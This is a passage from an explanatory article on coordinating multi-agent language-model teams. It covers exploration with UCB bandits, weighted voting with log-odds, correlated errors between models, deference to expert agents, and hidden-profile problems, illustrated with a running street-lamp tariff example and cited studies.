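If the orchestrator follows the routing rule every time, the directory receives no new results for the other agents, and a good agent that starts badly may never be given another task. Suppose an established agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and a newcomer would succeed 90 per cent of the time but fails its first task. If the orchestrator never uses the newcomer again, the team will succeed at about 100 fewer of the next 1,000 tasks than if it had given them all to the newcomer.

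Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. A common solution, the upper confidence bound (UCB), adds a bonus for uncertainty to each agent's success rate:

score = success rate + c√(ln t / n)

Here t is the number of tasks so far, n is the number the agent being scored has done, and c sets the size of the bonus. Suppose c is 1 and, after 20 tasks, agent A has succeeded at 12 of 16 and agent B at 2 of 4. A's score is 0.75 + 0.43 = 1.18, and B's is 0.50 + 0.87 = 1.37, so the next task goes to B. If B fails it, B's score drops to 1.18, just below A's new score of 1.19, and the orchestrator gives the next task to A. B will get another task later, because its bonus grows slowly while it waits.

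Language models don't explore reliably on their own. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 repeatedly assign arithmetic questions to one of two peers. One peer answered correctly 60 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. The prompt included each peer's record and a warning that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored. All three models still tended to settle on one peer within a few rounds, often the worse one.

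The researchers then tried to help the Qwen model choose between peers with success rates of 60 and 40 per cent. The table shows how often the model still chose the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds.

| Who applied the UCB method | Runs stuck on the worse peer |
|---|---|
| Nobody; the model saw only the peers' records | 50.0% |
| The model, using the formula in its prompt | 23.3% |
| A program calculated the scores and the model chose | 0% |
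| A program made the choice | 0% |

This is one small model on a very simple task, but it is a good reason to leave the calculation to a program.

Exploration is most useful when agents differ. Choi and colleagues built a more elaborate UCB method, MACE, which also factors in how much the agents' answers differ. They tested it on groups whose members consult each other before answering. In a group of GPT-5 and three much smaller models, average accuracy on difficult science questions was 57.6 per cent with MACE and 46.0 per cent when the models chose whom to consult. In a group of four stronger models, the figures were 76.5 and 72.2 per cent. With five copies of one model on mathematics problems, MACE beat the best alternative by less than a percentage point.

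Exploration can also reveal that a neglected agent has improved. *ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) describes a router that increases the uncertainty bonus for models it hasn't used recently and penalizes expensive models more heavily when spending exceeds a set limit. The router sends each new model 20 requests unconditionally, then selects it only on merit. In simulations, it adopted a good, cheap newcomer within about 142 requests and rejected a bad one every time, using about 1 per cent of requests for exploration.

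Recovery was slower when an existing model became worse and then improved again. The router cut that model's share of requests from 71 to 50 per cent during the decline, but after 608 more requests the share had risen only to 54 per cent. These tests all replayed stored answers with scores from another language model, so late or missing results in live use could slow the router further.

### Limiting exploration where failure is costly

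An operator may be unable to tolerate many failures while the orchestrator learns. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) proposes exploring only while total performance stays above a set share of what the usual choice would have achieved. Suppose the established agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the operator will accept losing up to a tenth of those successes. The team must then average at least 0.72 successes per task. Each task the established agent does adds an average surplus of 0.08 successes. A trial of an unknown agent could fail and use up 0.72 of that surplus, so the orchestrator needs nine ordinary tasks to offset one trial. Once the evidence shows that the newcomer succeeds at least half the time, a trial uses up only 0.22, which takes about three ordinary tasks to offset.

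Alternately building and spending the reserve works better than saving all of it before trying any new agent. But this method protects only the total, so when the reserve is large enough, it allows a trial on any task, including one where a single failure would be disastrous.

For such tasks, the operator can run the newcomer alongside the established agent but use only the established agent's answer. This takes an extra run, but the newcomer's mistakes do no harm, and the operator can see whether the two agents fail on the same cases. The newcomer can also practise on lower-stakes tasks of the same kind, though success on easy tasks may not carry over to harder ones.

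### Inferring abilities from behaviour

All of these methods learn from an agent's results, but an orchestrator may also be able to learn what a new partner can do by watching how it works. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, July 2026) presents a method for two partners who share a known goal. The method represents the partner's abilities as a list of yes-or-no entries, such as "can pick up objects in the kitchen".

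After each task, the method generates 500 possible lists and simulates how the pair would have done the task if each list were true. It keeps the lists whose simulated run resembles the real one. It assumes the partner has an ability if more than half of the lists kept so far include it. The agent then uses this estimate to plan the next task, even if that task is of a different kind.

In a simulated household with 20 possible abilities, the estimates of the partner's abilities were almost entirely right after five tasks. The partner could override the agent's actions, and the share that one type of partner had to override fell from about 75 per cent to below 30. In Overcooked, a cooking game with ten possible abilities, the method still got about two of the ten wrong after five tasks. The agent assigned fewer impossible actions, but with two of the three types of partner it needed almost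 as many corrections as before. There are often several equally good ways to prepare a dish, and an agent that knows its partner's abilities still can't tell which way the partner will choose.

People's abilities were harder to infer. In 225 recorded games by 15 participants, the original method got between 46 and 75 per cent of the abilities wrong, depending on which ones the players lacked. Comparing each game with many plausible simulated runs instead of one reduced this to between 27 and 39 per cent. For players who could not handle any of the three vegetables, the improved method got 29 per cent of abilities wrong, only slightly better than the 30 per cent error from assuming that they could do everything.

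In the street-lamp team, a coding agent that never runs its programs may lack the tool to do so, or it may have decided that a short calculation didn't need it. The operator can check the configuration to find out. Inference is more useful for an outside agent whose provider doesn't disclose its tools, but the method needs a simulator of the task, and its planning grows exponentially with the number of agents. A direct test will usually take less work, and until someone runs one, the directory should mark an inferred ability as a guess.

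### Assigned roles and chosen roles

So far, the orchestrator has made every assignment, but agents could choose their own work using what they can see of the others. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compared several ways of assigning roles. In one, a coordinator gave every agent a role and they all worked at once. In another, agents took turns in a fixed order, and each read the finished work of those before it, then chose a role or sat out. In a third, all the agents chose at the same time, seeing only the roles taken in earlier tasks.

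In a trial with eight agents, turn-taking had a quality score of 0.724, compared with 0.640 for the coordinator and 0.503 for simultaneous choice. With 16 agents, turn-taking beat the coordinator by 12 to 14 per cent on each of three models. The tasks were artificial, and language models scored the answers.

Agents that took turns could build on finished work as well as choose their roles, so the experiment doesn't show that choosing a role is better than being given one. In a separate comparison, free roles scored slightly higher than fixed roles for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.594 against 0.574) but lower for GLM-5 (0.519 against 0.574). GLM-5 still did better with turn-taking than with a coordinator, which suggests that much of the gain comes from seeing earlier work.

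Two experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) gave agents more freedom. In the first, 45 agents received the same instruction to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. They shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. Without assigned roles, the agents built their own tools and came to specialize in particular kinds of flaw. For comparison, the researchers assigned other agents parts of the code to work on independently.

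| Claude Mythos Preview | Flaws found | Tokens used | Flaws per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 agents with a forum | 266 | 27 million | 9.9 |
| Independent agents | 21 | 6.5 million | 3.2 |

The coordinated agents found three times as many flaws per token, but they could search anywhere. About half of their flaws were outside the core directories where the independent agents had to look, and within those directories Anthropic judged the two methods comparably efficient. The experiment shows that identical agents can divide up work without assigned roles, but not that their specialization or their forum made them more efficient. To test that, researchers would have to give both groups the same budget and search area. The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so an operator who wants to find as many as possible has reason to use both.

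In the second experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Some groups were told to form teams, others were told which teams to form, and the rest had a "CEO" agent that assigned the work. These instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad. The model mattered more. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the code, but few were accepted into the shared version. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had most of their changes accepted, largely because the agents avoided editing each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 had a high acceptance rate while also doing substantial work on shared files.

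These results are only weak evidence against assigning roles. When every game goes badly, the benefits of a better division of labour may not show up in the results. All the agents in a group also ran on the same model, so the CEO could not assign roles based on differences in general ability.

Identical agents need some way to avoid making the same choice. In an early version of the game experiment, all 30 agents started at once, and 18 of them created code branches with the same name. If the agents chose in turn and could see what the others had taken, they would avoid much of this duplication.

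## Combining answers when agents disagree

Agents that make the same choice waste effort when they are dividing up work, and they can make a wrong answer look certain when they are answering the same question. Suppose the orchestrator asks three agents whether the July tariff applies to street lamps. One agent, which has an excellent record in the directory, says yes, and two weaker ones say no. The orchestrator could follow the majority, follow the best agent, or weight each answer.

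### Weighting independent answers

The right weights can be calculated from the agents' accuracies if yes and no are equally likely beforehand, each agent is equally accurate whichever answer is right, and the agents make their mistakes independently. An agent with accuracy p says yes with probability p if the answer is yes, and with probability 1 − p if it is no. Its yes therefore multiplies the odds of yes by p/(1 − p), and its no divides them by the same number. For an agent that is right 90 per cent of the time, that number is nine.

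Because the agents are independent, their factors multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which each agent's vote has this weight:

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

The orchestrator adds up the weights behind each answer and chooses the answer with the larger total. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) credits this rule to Nitzan and Paroush, and *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives it as the rule least likely to be wrong when the agents are independent. If other evidence already favours yes, the orchestrator adds the logarithm of the odds in favour of yes to the total for yes.

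If the best of three agents is right 90 per cent of the time and the other two 60 per cent, their weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The two weaker agents can't outweigh the best one even together, so the rule always follows the best agent and is right much more often than a majority vote.

| Who is right | How often | Majority | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 32.4% | Right | Right |
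| The best and one other | 0.9 × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 43.2% | Right | Right |
| Only the best | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 14.4% | Wrong | Right |
| Only the other two | 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 3.6% | Right | Wrong |
| One of the others, or none | 6.4% | Wrong | Wrong |

Suppose three agents answer yes-or-no questions independently, one with 90 per cent accuracy and two with 60 per cent. The majority answer is right 79.2 per cent of the time, which is less often than the best agent alone. Both weaker agents disagree with the best one on 18 per cent of questions, and the best agent is right on 80 per cent of those. At least six agents with 60 per cent accuracy would all have to disagree with the best agent before their answer was more likely to be right.

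Voting helps when the agents are closer in ability. With accuracies of 80, 70 and 70 per cent, the two weaker agents have more combined weight than the best one (1.69 against 1.39), and the vote is right 82.6 per cent of the time. As *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) points out, equally accurate agents get equal weights, which makes the rule an ordinary majority vote.

*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) extends the rule to questions with more than two possible answers. If there are m wrong answers and an agent's mistakes are spread evenly among them, its weight becomes ln(mp/(1 − p)). Agreement counts for more than it does on a yes-or-no question, because two agents are unlikely to choose the same wrong answer by chance. If the tariff question had four possible answers, and the two weaker agents agreed on one while the best agent chose another, the best agent would be right only 55 per cent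 of the time, compared with 80 per cent with two.

The weights are only as accurate as the competence estimates behind them. The mathematics agent's entry gives an accuracy of 85 per cent, but its interval runs from 76 to 91, so its weight could be from 1.15 to 2.31. An agent that succeeded in all 12 of its trials would get an infinite weight from its raw success rate, but the directory's adjusted estimate of 13/14 gives it a more reasonable 2.56. Σ-Mem's weighted vote adds its own scores instead of log-odds.

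### When agents make the same mistakes

If three agents are each right 70 per cent of the time and make independent mistakes, all three are right on 34.3 per cent of questions and exactly two on 44.1 per cent. The majority is therefore right 78.4 per cent of the time. If the agents always make mistakes on the same questions, the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time, so running the second and third agents adds expense without improving accuracy.

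Most teams fall somewhere in between. In the example directory, the mathematics agent failed 12 of 80 test problems and the coding agent failed 10, including 9 that both failed, so both were right on 67. If they give the same wrong formula whenever both fail, they agree on 76 problems and are right on 67 of those, or 88 per cent. The coding agent's agreement then raises confidence in the mathematics agent's answer from 85 to 88 per cent. If their mistakes were independent, it would raise confidence to about 98 per cent.

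Log-odds weights count the same evidence twice when agents make the same mistakes. Suppose two copies of one model, each right 85 per cent of the time, always give the same answer, and a third agent with 95 per cent accuracy disagrees. The copies' weights add up to 3.47, so they outvote the third agent, whose weight is 2.94. But the second copy adds no information, so the pair should have a weight of only 1.73. The third agent is right in 77 per cent of these disagreements.

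Agents built on the same model can make very similar choices. Besides the 18 of 30 that chose the same branch name, Anthropic describes a fiction workshop in which several agents, without being told what to write about, called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When it asked another group to create something impressive, over half of the agents built either a ray tracer, which simulates light, or a compiler that can compile itself. These are choices rather than mistakes, so they are only indirect evidence that agents' errors are correlated. But the agents with similar projects also ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned each other.

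Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of 1,000 items was the most common choice among 100 people. Kohli then estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

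effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the result above 1/0.391, or 2.6.

The panel of nine models was right 72.0 per cent of the time, but models with the same accuracies and independent errors would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. All nine agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1 per cent of them, whereas independent errors would predict 0.02 per cent. Weighting the votes by accuracy raised the panel's score by only 0.2 points. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies.

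The best single model scored 71.8 per cent on these items and beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points on three other tests. This comparison slightly favours the single model, because Kohli picked the best model using the same answers. Many of the items are ambiguous, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose.

Questions with clearer answers show a similar pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. Giving agreement extra weight because there are many possible answers would be badly misleading here, because it assumes that models that make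 mistakes will choose different wrong answers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar errors when they are more accurate or come from the same developer. Replacing every agent with a more accurate model may therefore make the agents worse at catching each other's errors.

The following formula for two agents with error rates e₁ and e₂ shows why variety has a limited effect:

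shared errors = e₁e₂ + r√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

Choosing a more accurate second agent may do more good than choosing one from another company. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured an error correlation of 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. If two agents each misread one tariff table in ten, they would both misread 4.2 per cent of tables at the higher correlation and 3.3 per cent at the lower, compared with 1 per cent if their errors were uncorrelated. The study used probes, which are small classifiers that read from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. Pairing different families cut the share of false claims that both probes accepted from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, but with another kind of probe the share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

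Knowing the correlation between every pair of agents isn't enough to tell how accurately a team would vote. In an invented example, two teams have three agents each, and the table lists which agents fail on each of four equally common kinds of question.

| Kind of question | Team 1: who is wrong | Team 2: who is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | Nobody |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
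| 4 | C | B and C |

In both teams, every agent is wrong half the time and no two agents' errors are correlated. Yet Team 1's majority is right on three kinds of question, while Team 2's is right on only one. The directory should therefore record which cases each agent got wrong, so that a program can count how often any group of agents is wrong together.

Such records can also be used to calculate the most that voting or routing could achieve. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, notes that any method that picks one of the agents' answers must fail when they are all wrong. In one of Chen's tests, all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so no such method could have scored above 94.8 per cent. On a broad set of hard questions, the best of 15 models scored 85 per cent and at least one model was right on 97 per cent, so perfect selection would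 have added 12 percentage points. In practice, selection can fall far short of this limit. Chen trained programs to choose a model for each question on an easier mixture of tests, and they captured almost none of the available gain. When GPT-5-mini chose from descriptions of the models' strengths, it picked the best overall model every time, so it did no better than that model alone.

Agreement can still be useful evidence. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that agreement between different models can identify correct reasoning better than process reward models, which are trained to score each step. This works when models that are wrong give different answers, as they often can in mathematics, where a wrong final number could be almost anything. When models make the same mistake, they will agree on a wrong answer, and counting votes will not reveal the error.

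A simple test can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking both agents about a claim and, separately, its opposite. If both accept "the July tariff applies to street lamps" and both accept "the July tariff does not apply to street lamps", they certainly share an error. The test exposed between 30 and 78 per cent of the shared errors in the models' written answers. It can't detect a shared error when both agents accept the false claim and reject the true one, so passing it is weak evidence that they are right.

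### What happens when agents discuss

Instead of having the orchestrator combine finished answers, agents could discuss the question. The agent that knows best should then be able to explain why the others are wrong. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested whether discussion lets a team do as well as its best-informed member.

The first experiments used three exercises that psychologists give to human groups. In NASA Moon Survival and Lost at Sea, a team ranks 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash landing or a yacht fire. In Student Body President, which is a hidden profile, it ranks four candidates. The score is the sum of the distances between each item's position in the team's ranking and its correct position, so lower is better. Each team had four agents, running on Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini or a mixture of the two.

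Each agent first answered alone. The agents then stated their answers, spoke in random order in each of four rounds, and gave final answers. A majority vote of these decided the team's answer. To create an expert, the researchers gave one agent all the information behind the correct ranking. They told some teams which agent was the expert and instructed them to start from its ranking and avoid compromise. They also ran teams in which all four agents had the expert information, to check whether discussion itself made the answers worse.

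| Ranking error | Expert alone | Four experts | One expert, team not told | One expert, team told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA Moon Survival | 15.0 | 16.2 | 25.1 | 25.4 |
| Lost at Sea | 21.4 | 19.1 | 31.8 | 30.6 |
| Student Body President | 2.6 | 1.8 | 6.1 | 4.6 |

Teams of four experts did about as well as a single expert, so discussion was harmless when everyone was well informed. Teams with only one expert did far worse, and telling them who the expert was barely helped on the two survival tasks. The researchers also divided the expert information among the four agents. Telling these teams who knew what cut the average excess error in Student Body President from 66 to 17 per cent, but in NASA Moon Survival it stayed at about 110 per cent.

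Pappu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is using expertise, not identifying it. The results on the survival tasks support this. But GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku are small, old models, and ranking 15 items makes compromise easy, because agents that disagree about an item's position can settle on one in between.

### Is using expertise really the bottleneck?

The same study also tested stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. The benchmarks covered broad academic knowledge (MMLU Pro), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), short factual questions (SimpleQA), very hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) and mathematics (MATH-500). In these tests, the "expert" for each question was a model that had answered it correctly, chosen at random if there were several. If no model had, the expert was the one with the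 highest overall accuracy.

In the table, the identification gap is how much a team's score improved when the team learned who the expert was. The use gap is how far that score still fell short of the share of questions that at least one member had answered correctly. Scores are percentages, and gaps are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Best model alone | Team not told | Team told | At least one right | Identification gap | Use gap |
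|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 91.8 | 0 | 5.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.0 | 76.0 | 83.0 | 88.8 | 7 | 5.8 |
| SimpleQA | 52.0 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 62.3 | 9 | 2.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 47.5 | 8 | 11.5 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 12 | 4 |

The identification gap is larger on three of the five benchmarks and on average (7.2 points against 5.9). Once teams knew the expert, they also beat their best single model on four benchmarks. These results don't support the claim that using expertise is the main bottleneck, although with only 100 questions per benchmark, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

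The wording of the instructions also affects the comparison. The researchers used a program to search for the most effective way to tell each team about its expert. On SimpleQA, the program chose a prompt saying that the expert's first answer was "known to be correct", which makes using the expertise much easier. On GPQA Diamond and MATH-500, it kept the original sentence, which described the agent only as "the relative expert on this topic". Identifying the expert was still the larger problem on those two benchmarks.

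A real team could not expect the same gains from its directory, because the researchers needed the answer key to decide who the expert was. Their method even labels a model as the expert when it guesses correctly, which would happen a quarter of the time on a four-option science question. A directory could record only that GPT-5 is usually the best member on broad academic questions. The simplest way to use that information is to give GPT-5 every such question, and the best single model did slightly better than the uninformed team on four benchmarks and 10.5 points better on MATH-500.

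On all five benchmarks, the uninformed discussion still scored higher than a majority vote among the four models reasoning separately, by 2 points on MATH-500 and 14 on Humanity's Last Exam. If an operator doesn't know which agent is best, a discussion may justify the tokens it uses.

### Deferring and averaging

An agent can defer to a better-informed agent by adopting its answer, or average by treating that answer as one opinion among several and looking for a position in between. In one NASA discussion, a non-expert wanted to move a portable heater up the list. The expert explained that the heater shouldn't move because the crew would be on the light side of the moon and their spacesuits controlled temperature. Another agent still proposed eighth place as a compromise.

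Pappu and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro count such moves in 30 conversations for each exercise, all from teams that knew who the expert was. Two people checked 50 conversations and agreed with 94 per cent of the labels. Teams whose members deferred more fell less far short of their expert, with correlations of −0.44 in NASA Moon Survival and −0.68 in Student Body President. Teams fell further short when they compromised more (0.55 and 0.69) or when their expert gave way more (0.58 and 0.61). The pattern in Lost at Sea was similar but not statistically significant. These correlations don't prove that compromise caused the errors, since a less convincing expert could lead to both.

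In one experiment, telling agents in their prompts that the safest strategy was to copy the expert's ranking exactly reduced the error in NASA Moon Survival from 23.2 to 16.8. The expert alone still did better, at 13.6. An orchestrator that already knows whose answer it wants should therefore use that answer without a discussion.

Larger teams fell further short of their expert. Across teams of two, four and eight agents, team size correlated with the shortfall at 0.32 to 0.59, whether or not the team knew who the expert was. Each larger team had more non-experts but still only one expert, so the result shows that extra uninformed members dilute expertise and may not apply to large teams of experts.

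Averaging can be the right method for a numerical answer if the weights are right. Suppose the mathematics agent's estimates of the annual savings are typically off by £2,000 and another agent's by £6,000, and their errors are independent and unbiased. The best average weights each estimate by one over the square of its typical error, which gives the mathematics agent 90 per cent of the weight. The result is typically off by about £1,900. An equal average would typically be off by about £3,160, and the mathematics agent's estimate alone by £2,000. With a gap this large, deferring to the mathematics agent is almost as good as the best average, and it doesn't require an accurate estimate of the weaker agent's error.

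Compromise may help protect a team from sabotage. In another test, Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to make the team's result worse. Performance on the two survival tasks hardly changed, perhaps because the other agents' compromises reduced the effect of the saboteur's suggestions. The evidence is thin, with only three runs per condition, and the final majority vote would limit one saboteur's influence anyway. The researchers also never presented the saboteur as an expert, and a team that had learned to defer might do much worse if the directory recommended the wrong agent.

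Neither compromise nor voting helps when most agents are wrong in the same way. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) examines teams in which most agents have instructions that favour the same wrong answer. In its proposed method, the agents take turns extending a single piece of reasoning, so the minority can correct an error before anyone reaches a conclusion. This substantially improved accuracy when most agents had such instructions, and made little difference on average when only a minority did.

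### Judging peers before seeing their answers

An agent that receives conflicting answers could use the other agents' track records to decide which to believe. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, found that small models tend to ignore those records if they see the current answers at the same time. They trained models alongside two peers, one of which had always been right and the other always wrong. In the test, they switched the peers' roles, so that the previously reliable peer got the current question wrong and the other got it right. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse. But when the peers gave their reasoning, Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy on mathematics fell only from 86.5 to 81.1 per cent, which suggests that it was judging mainly by how convincing the current answers looked.

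Epistemic Context Learning (ECL) separates judging the peers from judging their current answers. The model first sees only the peers' answers to earlier questions, usually five, and summarises how reliable each peer is. It then receives this summary with the new question and the peers' current answers, but not the earlier ones. A persuasive new answer therefore can't influence the model's assessment of the peer that gave it. One version of ECL also asks the model to name the most trustworthy peer. The researchers trained two small models to do this, rewarding them for naming the right peer, and only prompted the larger models.

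On each question in the harder tests, one of the four peers was right and the other three argued for wrong answers. The table gives the results for the version that names a peer, on 40 graduate-level science questions, with the peers' reasoning hidden. "Reversed" means that the usually reliable peer was wrong on the current question and a usually unreliable one was right.

| Accuracy | DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
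|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.0% |
| With peers, no history | 77.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| ECL | 82.5% | 85.0% | 97.5% |
| ECL, reliability reversed | 62.5% | 75.0% | 35.0% |
| No history, all peers wrong | 57.5% | 77.5% | 72.5% |
| ECL, all peers wrong | 45.0% | 72.5% | 35.0% |
| ECL with the model's own reasoning, all peers wrong | 65.0% | 80.0% | 55.0% |

Gemini's results show both the benefit and the danger of trusting a peer's record. Gemini almost always followed the reliable peer to the right answer. When that peer was wrong, Gemini's accuracy fell to 35 per cent, although it could answer 90 per cent of these questions alone. GPT-5-mini gained nothing from ECL here but also lost less. With only 40 questions, each answer changes accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, so the small differences in the table mean little, but Gemini's drop is far too large to be due to chance.

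In the last row, Zhou and colleagues had the model work out its own answer and then consider that reasoning alongside the peers' answers. When every peer was wrong, all three models did better than with ordinary ECL, but all except GPT-5-mini still did much worse than they could alone. An orchestrator that can answer a question itself should therefore do so before it reads the other agents' answers, and should check when its answer unexpectedly conflicts with a trusted agent's.

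The history ECL uses also lacks the correct answers, so the model can recognize a reliable peer only if it can mark the peers' past answers itself. On the science questions, the larger models identified the right peer at least 85 per cent of the time, but the two small ones did so only 40 to 53 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 25 per cent. The model would not need to mark answers if a directory held checked results. The tests also made the records unusually easy to interpret, because five questions are enough to tell a peer that is always right from one that is always wrong. Telling an agent with 85 per cent accuracy from one with 80 per cent would take hundreds of questions.

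### When to defer, weight or ask for evidence

If an answer is easy to check, the orchestrator should ask for evidence before it counts votes. An agent that says the July tariff applies to street lamps can quote the relevant line of the notice, and a program can confirm that the line is there. A fluent explanation is not enough, because the unreliable peers in the ECL tests could write confident arguments for any answer the researchers gave them.

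If one agent has relevant information that the others lack, the orchestrator should defer to it. For example, if the retrieval agent has read the tariff notice and two others are relying on tariffs from their training, their votes should not count against it, however accurate they usually are. If no agent has such an advantage, the orchestrator should defer to an agent whose weight exceeds the combined weight of the agents that disagree with it. In this comparison, agents that usually fail together should count as little more than one.

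Weighted voting works well for agents that have similar ability and mostly make different mistakes. The agents should answer before they see each other's answers, because an agent that copies another adds no evidence. A program should add up the weighted votes.

Disagreement is useful even when it can't change the chosen answer, because it shows when to pay for a check. With the three independent agents from the earlier example, whose accuracies are 90, 60 and 60 per cent, the orchestrator always prefers the best agent's answer to the others'. But the others' votes affect whether it should rely on that answer or ask the council engineer, who charges 40 and is always right.

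| The two weaker agents | Chance that the best agent is right | Ask the engineer if a failure costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Both agree with it | 95% | 850 |
| One agrees, one disagrees | 90% | 400 |
| Both disagree with it | 80% | 200 |

If the agents tend to make the same mistakes, the orchestrator should give their agreement less weight, and the threshold of 850 is too high. If the retrieval agent never mentions the notice, all three agents may agree on the old tariff, and the orchestrator will have no disagreement to investigate.

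## Bringing out facts that only one agent holds

A team can agree on the wrong answer even when every agent reasons well from what it knows. This happens in a hidden profile, where the facts all the agents share point to the wrong option. Suppose the council asks the street-lamp team to choose between two lamp suppliers, A and B, and that the following invented facts matter equally.

| Fact | Favours | Who knows it |
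|---|---|---|
| A quotes a lower price | A | All four agents |
| A can deliver sooner | A | All four agents |
| A's price leaves out removing the old lamps | B | Retrieval agent |
| B's lamps use less electricity | B | Mathematics agent |
| A's brackets don't fit a third of the council's poles | B | Coding agent |
| The council wants a ten-year guarantee, which only B offers | B | Orchestrator |

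Each agent knows two facts favouring A and one favouring B, so all four vote for A. Together, they know four facts favouring B and only two favouring A.

### Why weighted votes fail

Weighting the votes by general competence can't help, because no agent voted for B. It only makes A, the wrong choice, look almost certain to be right. If each agent is usually right 85 per cent of the time and the orchestrator treats their errors as independent, four votes for A imply a 99.9 per cent chance that A is right.

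Asking the agents how confident they are doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the suppliers start at even odds and each fact doubles the odds of the supplier it favours. Each agent then correctly puts the odds at 2 to 1 for A. Multiplying the four agents' odds gives 16 to 1 for A, but this counts each shared fact four times. Counting every fact once gives 4 to 1 for B. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* has a similar example, in which three people all know the same two incriminating facts about a suspect and each knows a different exonerating one. In a confidence-weighted vote, they find the suspect guilty, although three of the five facts are exonerating.

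The orchestrator could correct the calculation if it knew which facts the agents shared. The two shared facts alone give odds of 4 to 1 for A, and the product counts them three extra times. Dividing 16 by 4 × 4 × 4 gives 1/4, which is 4 to 1 for B. But an orchestrator seldom knows how much of each agent's confidence comes from shared facts, and the simplest way to find out is to ask the agents for their facts.

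### What helps human groups

Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced hidden profiles to psychology in 1985. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* describes a typical task, in which three judges choose between two job candidates. Candidate A has six strengths and three weaknesses, and candidate B has three strengths and six weaknesses. Every judge knows all of A's weaknesses and all of B's strengths, but only two of A's strengths and two of B's weaknesses, so each judge prefers B.

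Groups could solve such tasks by talking, but they usually spend too much of the discussion on what everyone already knows. Lu, Yuan and McLeod's 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to choose the best option than groups whose members all had the full information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021) report in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* that, in the same meta-analysis, decision quality had a correlation of 0.56 with how much of the unique information a group pooled, but only 0.25 with how much the discussion focused on it. Bringing out every unique fact therefore seems to matter more than discussing those facts at length.

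Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum (1995), in *Expert Roles and Information Exchange During Discussion*, tested whether it helps to know who knows what. Groups of three read a murder mystery, then met to pick the guilty suspect. Each member's version left out some critical clues, but together the group had them all. When the researchers told each group which member had extra information about each suspect, groups mentioned more of the unshared clues and were more likely to pick the right suspect. Forewarning individuals that they would receive more information about a particular suspect did not have these benefits. For an agent team, this suggests that an agent's speciality should appear in a directory that the other agents can read, not only in its own instructions.

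Most of the group may need to know which member is best informed. In an experiment described by Social Science Space (2013), researchers gave one member more information than the others and varied how many members knew who this expert was. Groups discussed unique information much more thoroughly when a majority knew than when half or fewer did.

Groups are also more likely to solve a hidden profile if they exchange facts before preferences. Nicholson and colleagues describe a 2010 study in which 40 per cent of groups that did so succeeded, compared with 7 per cent of those that began with preferences. In a related experiment, people working from made-up information about their groupmates found the answer 61 per cent of the time if they didn't know the others' preferences and 28 per cent if they did. Knowing the preferences made people less likely to find the answer even when one groupmate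 preferred the right option.

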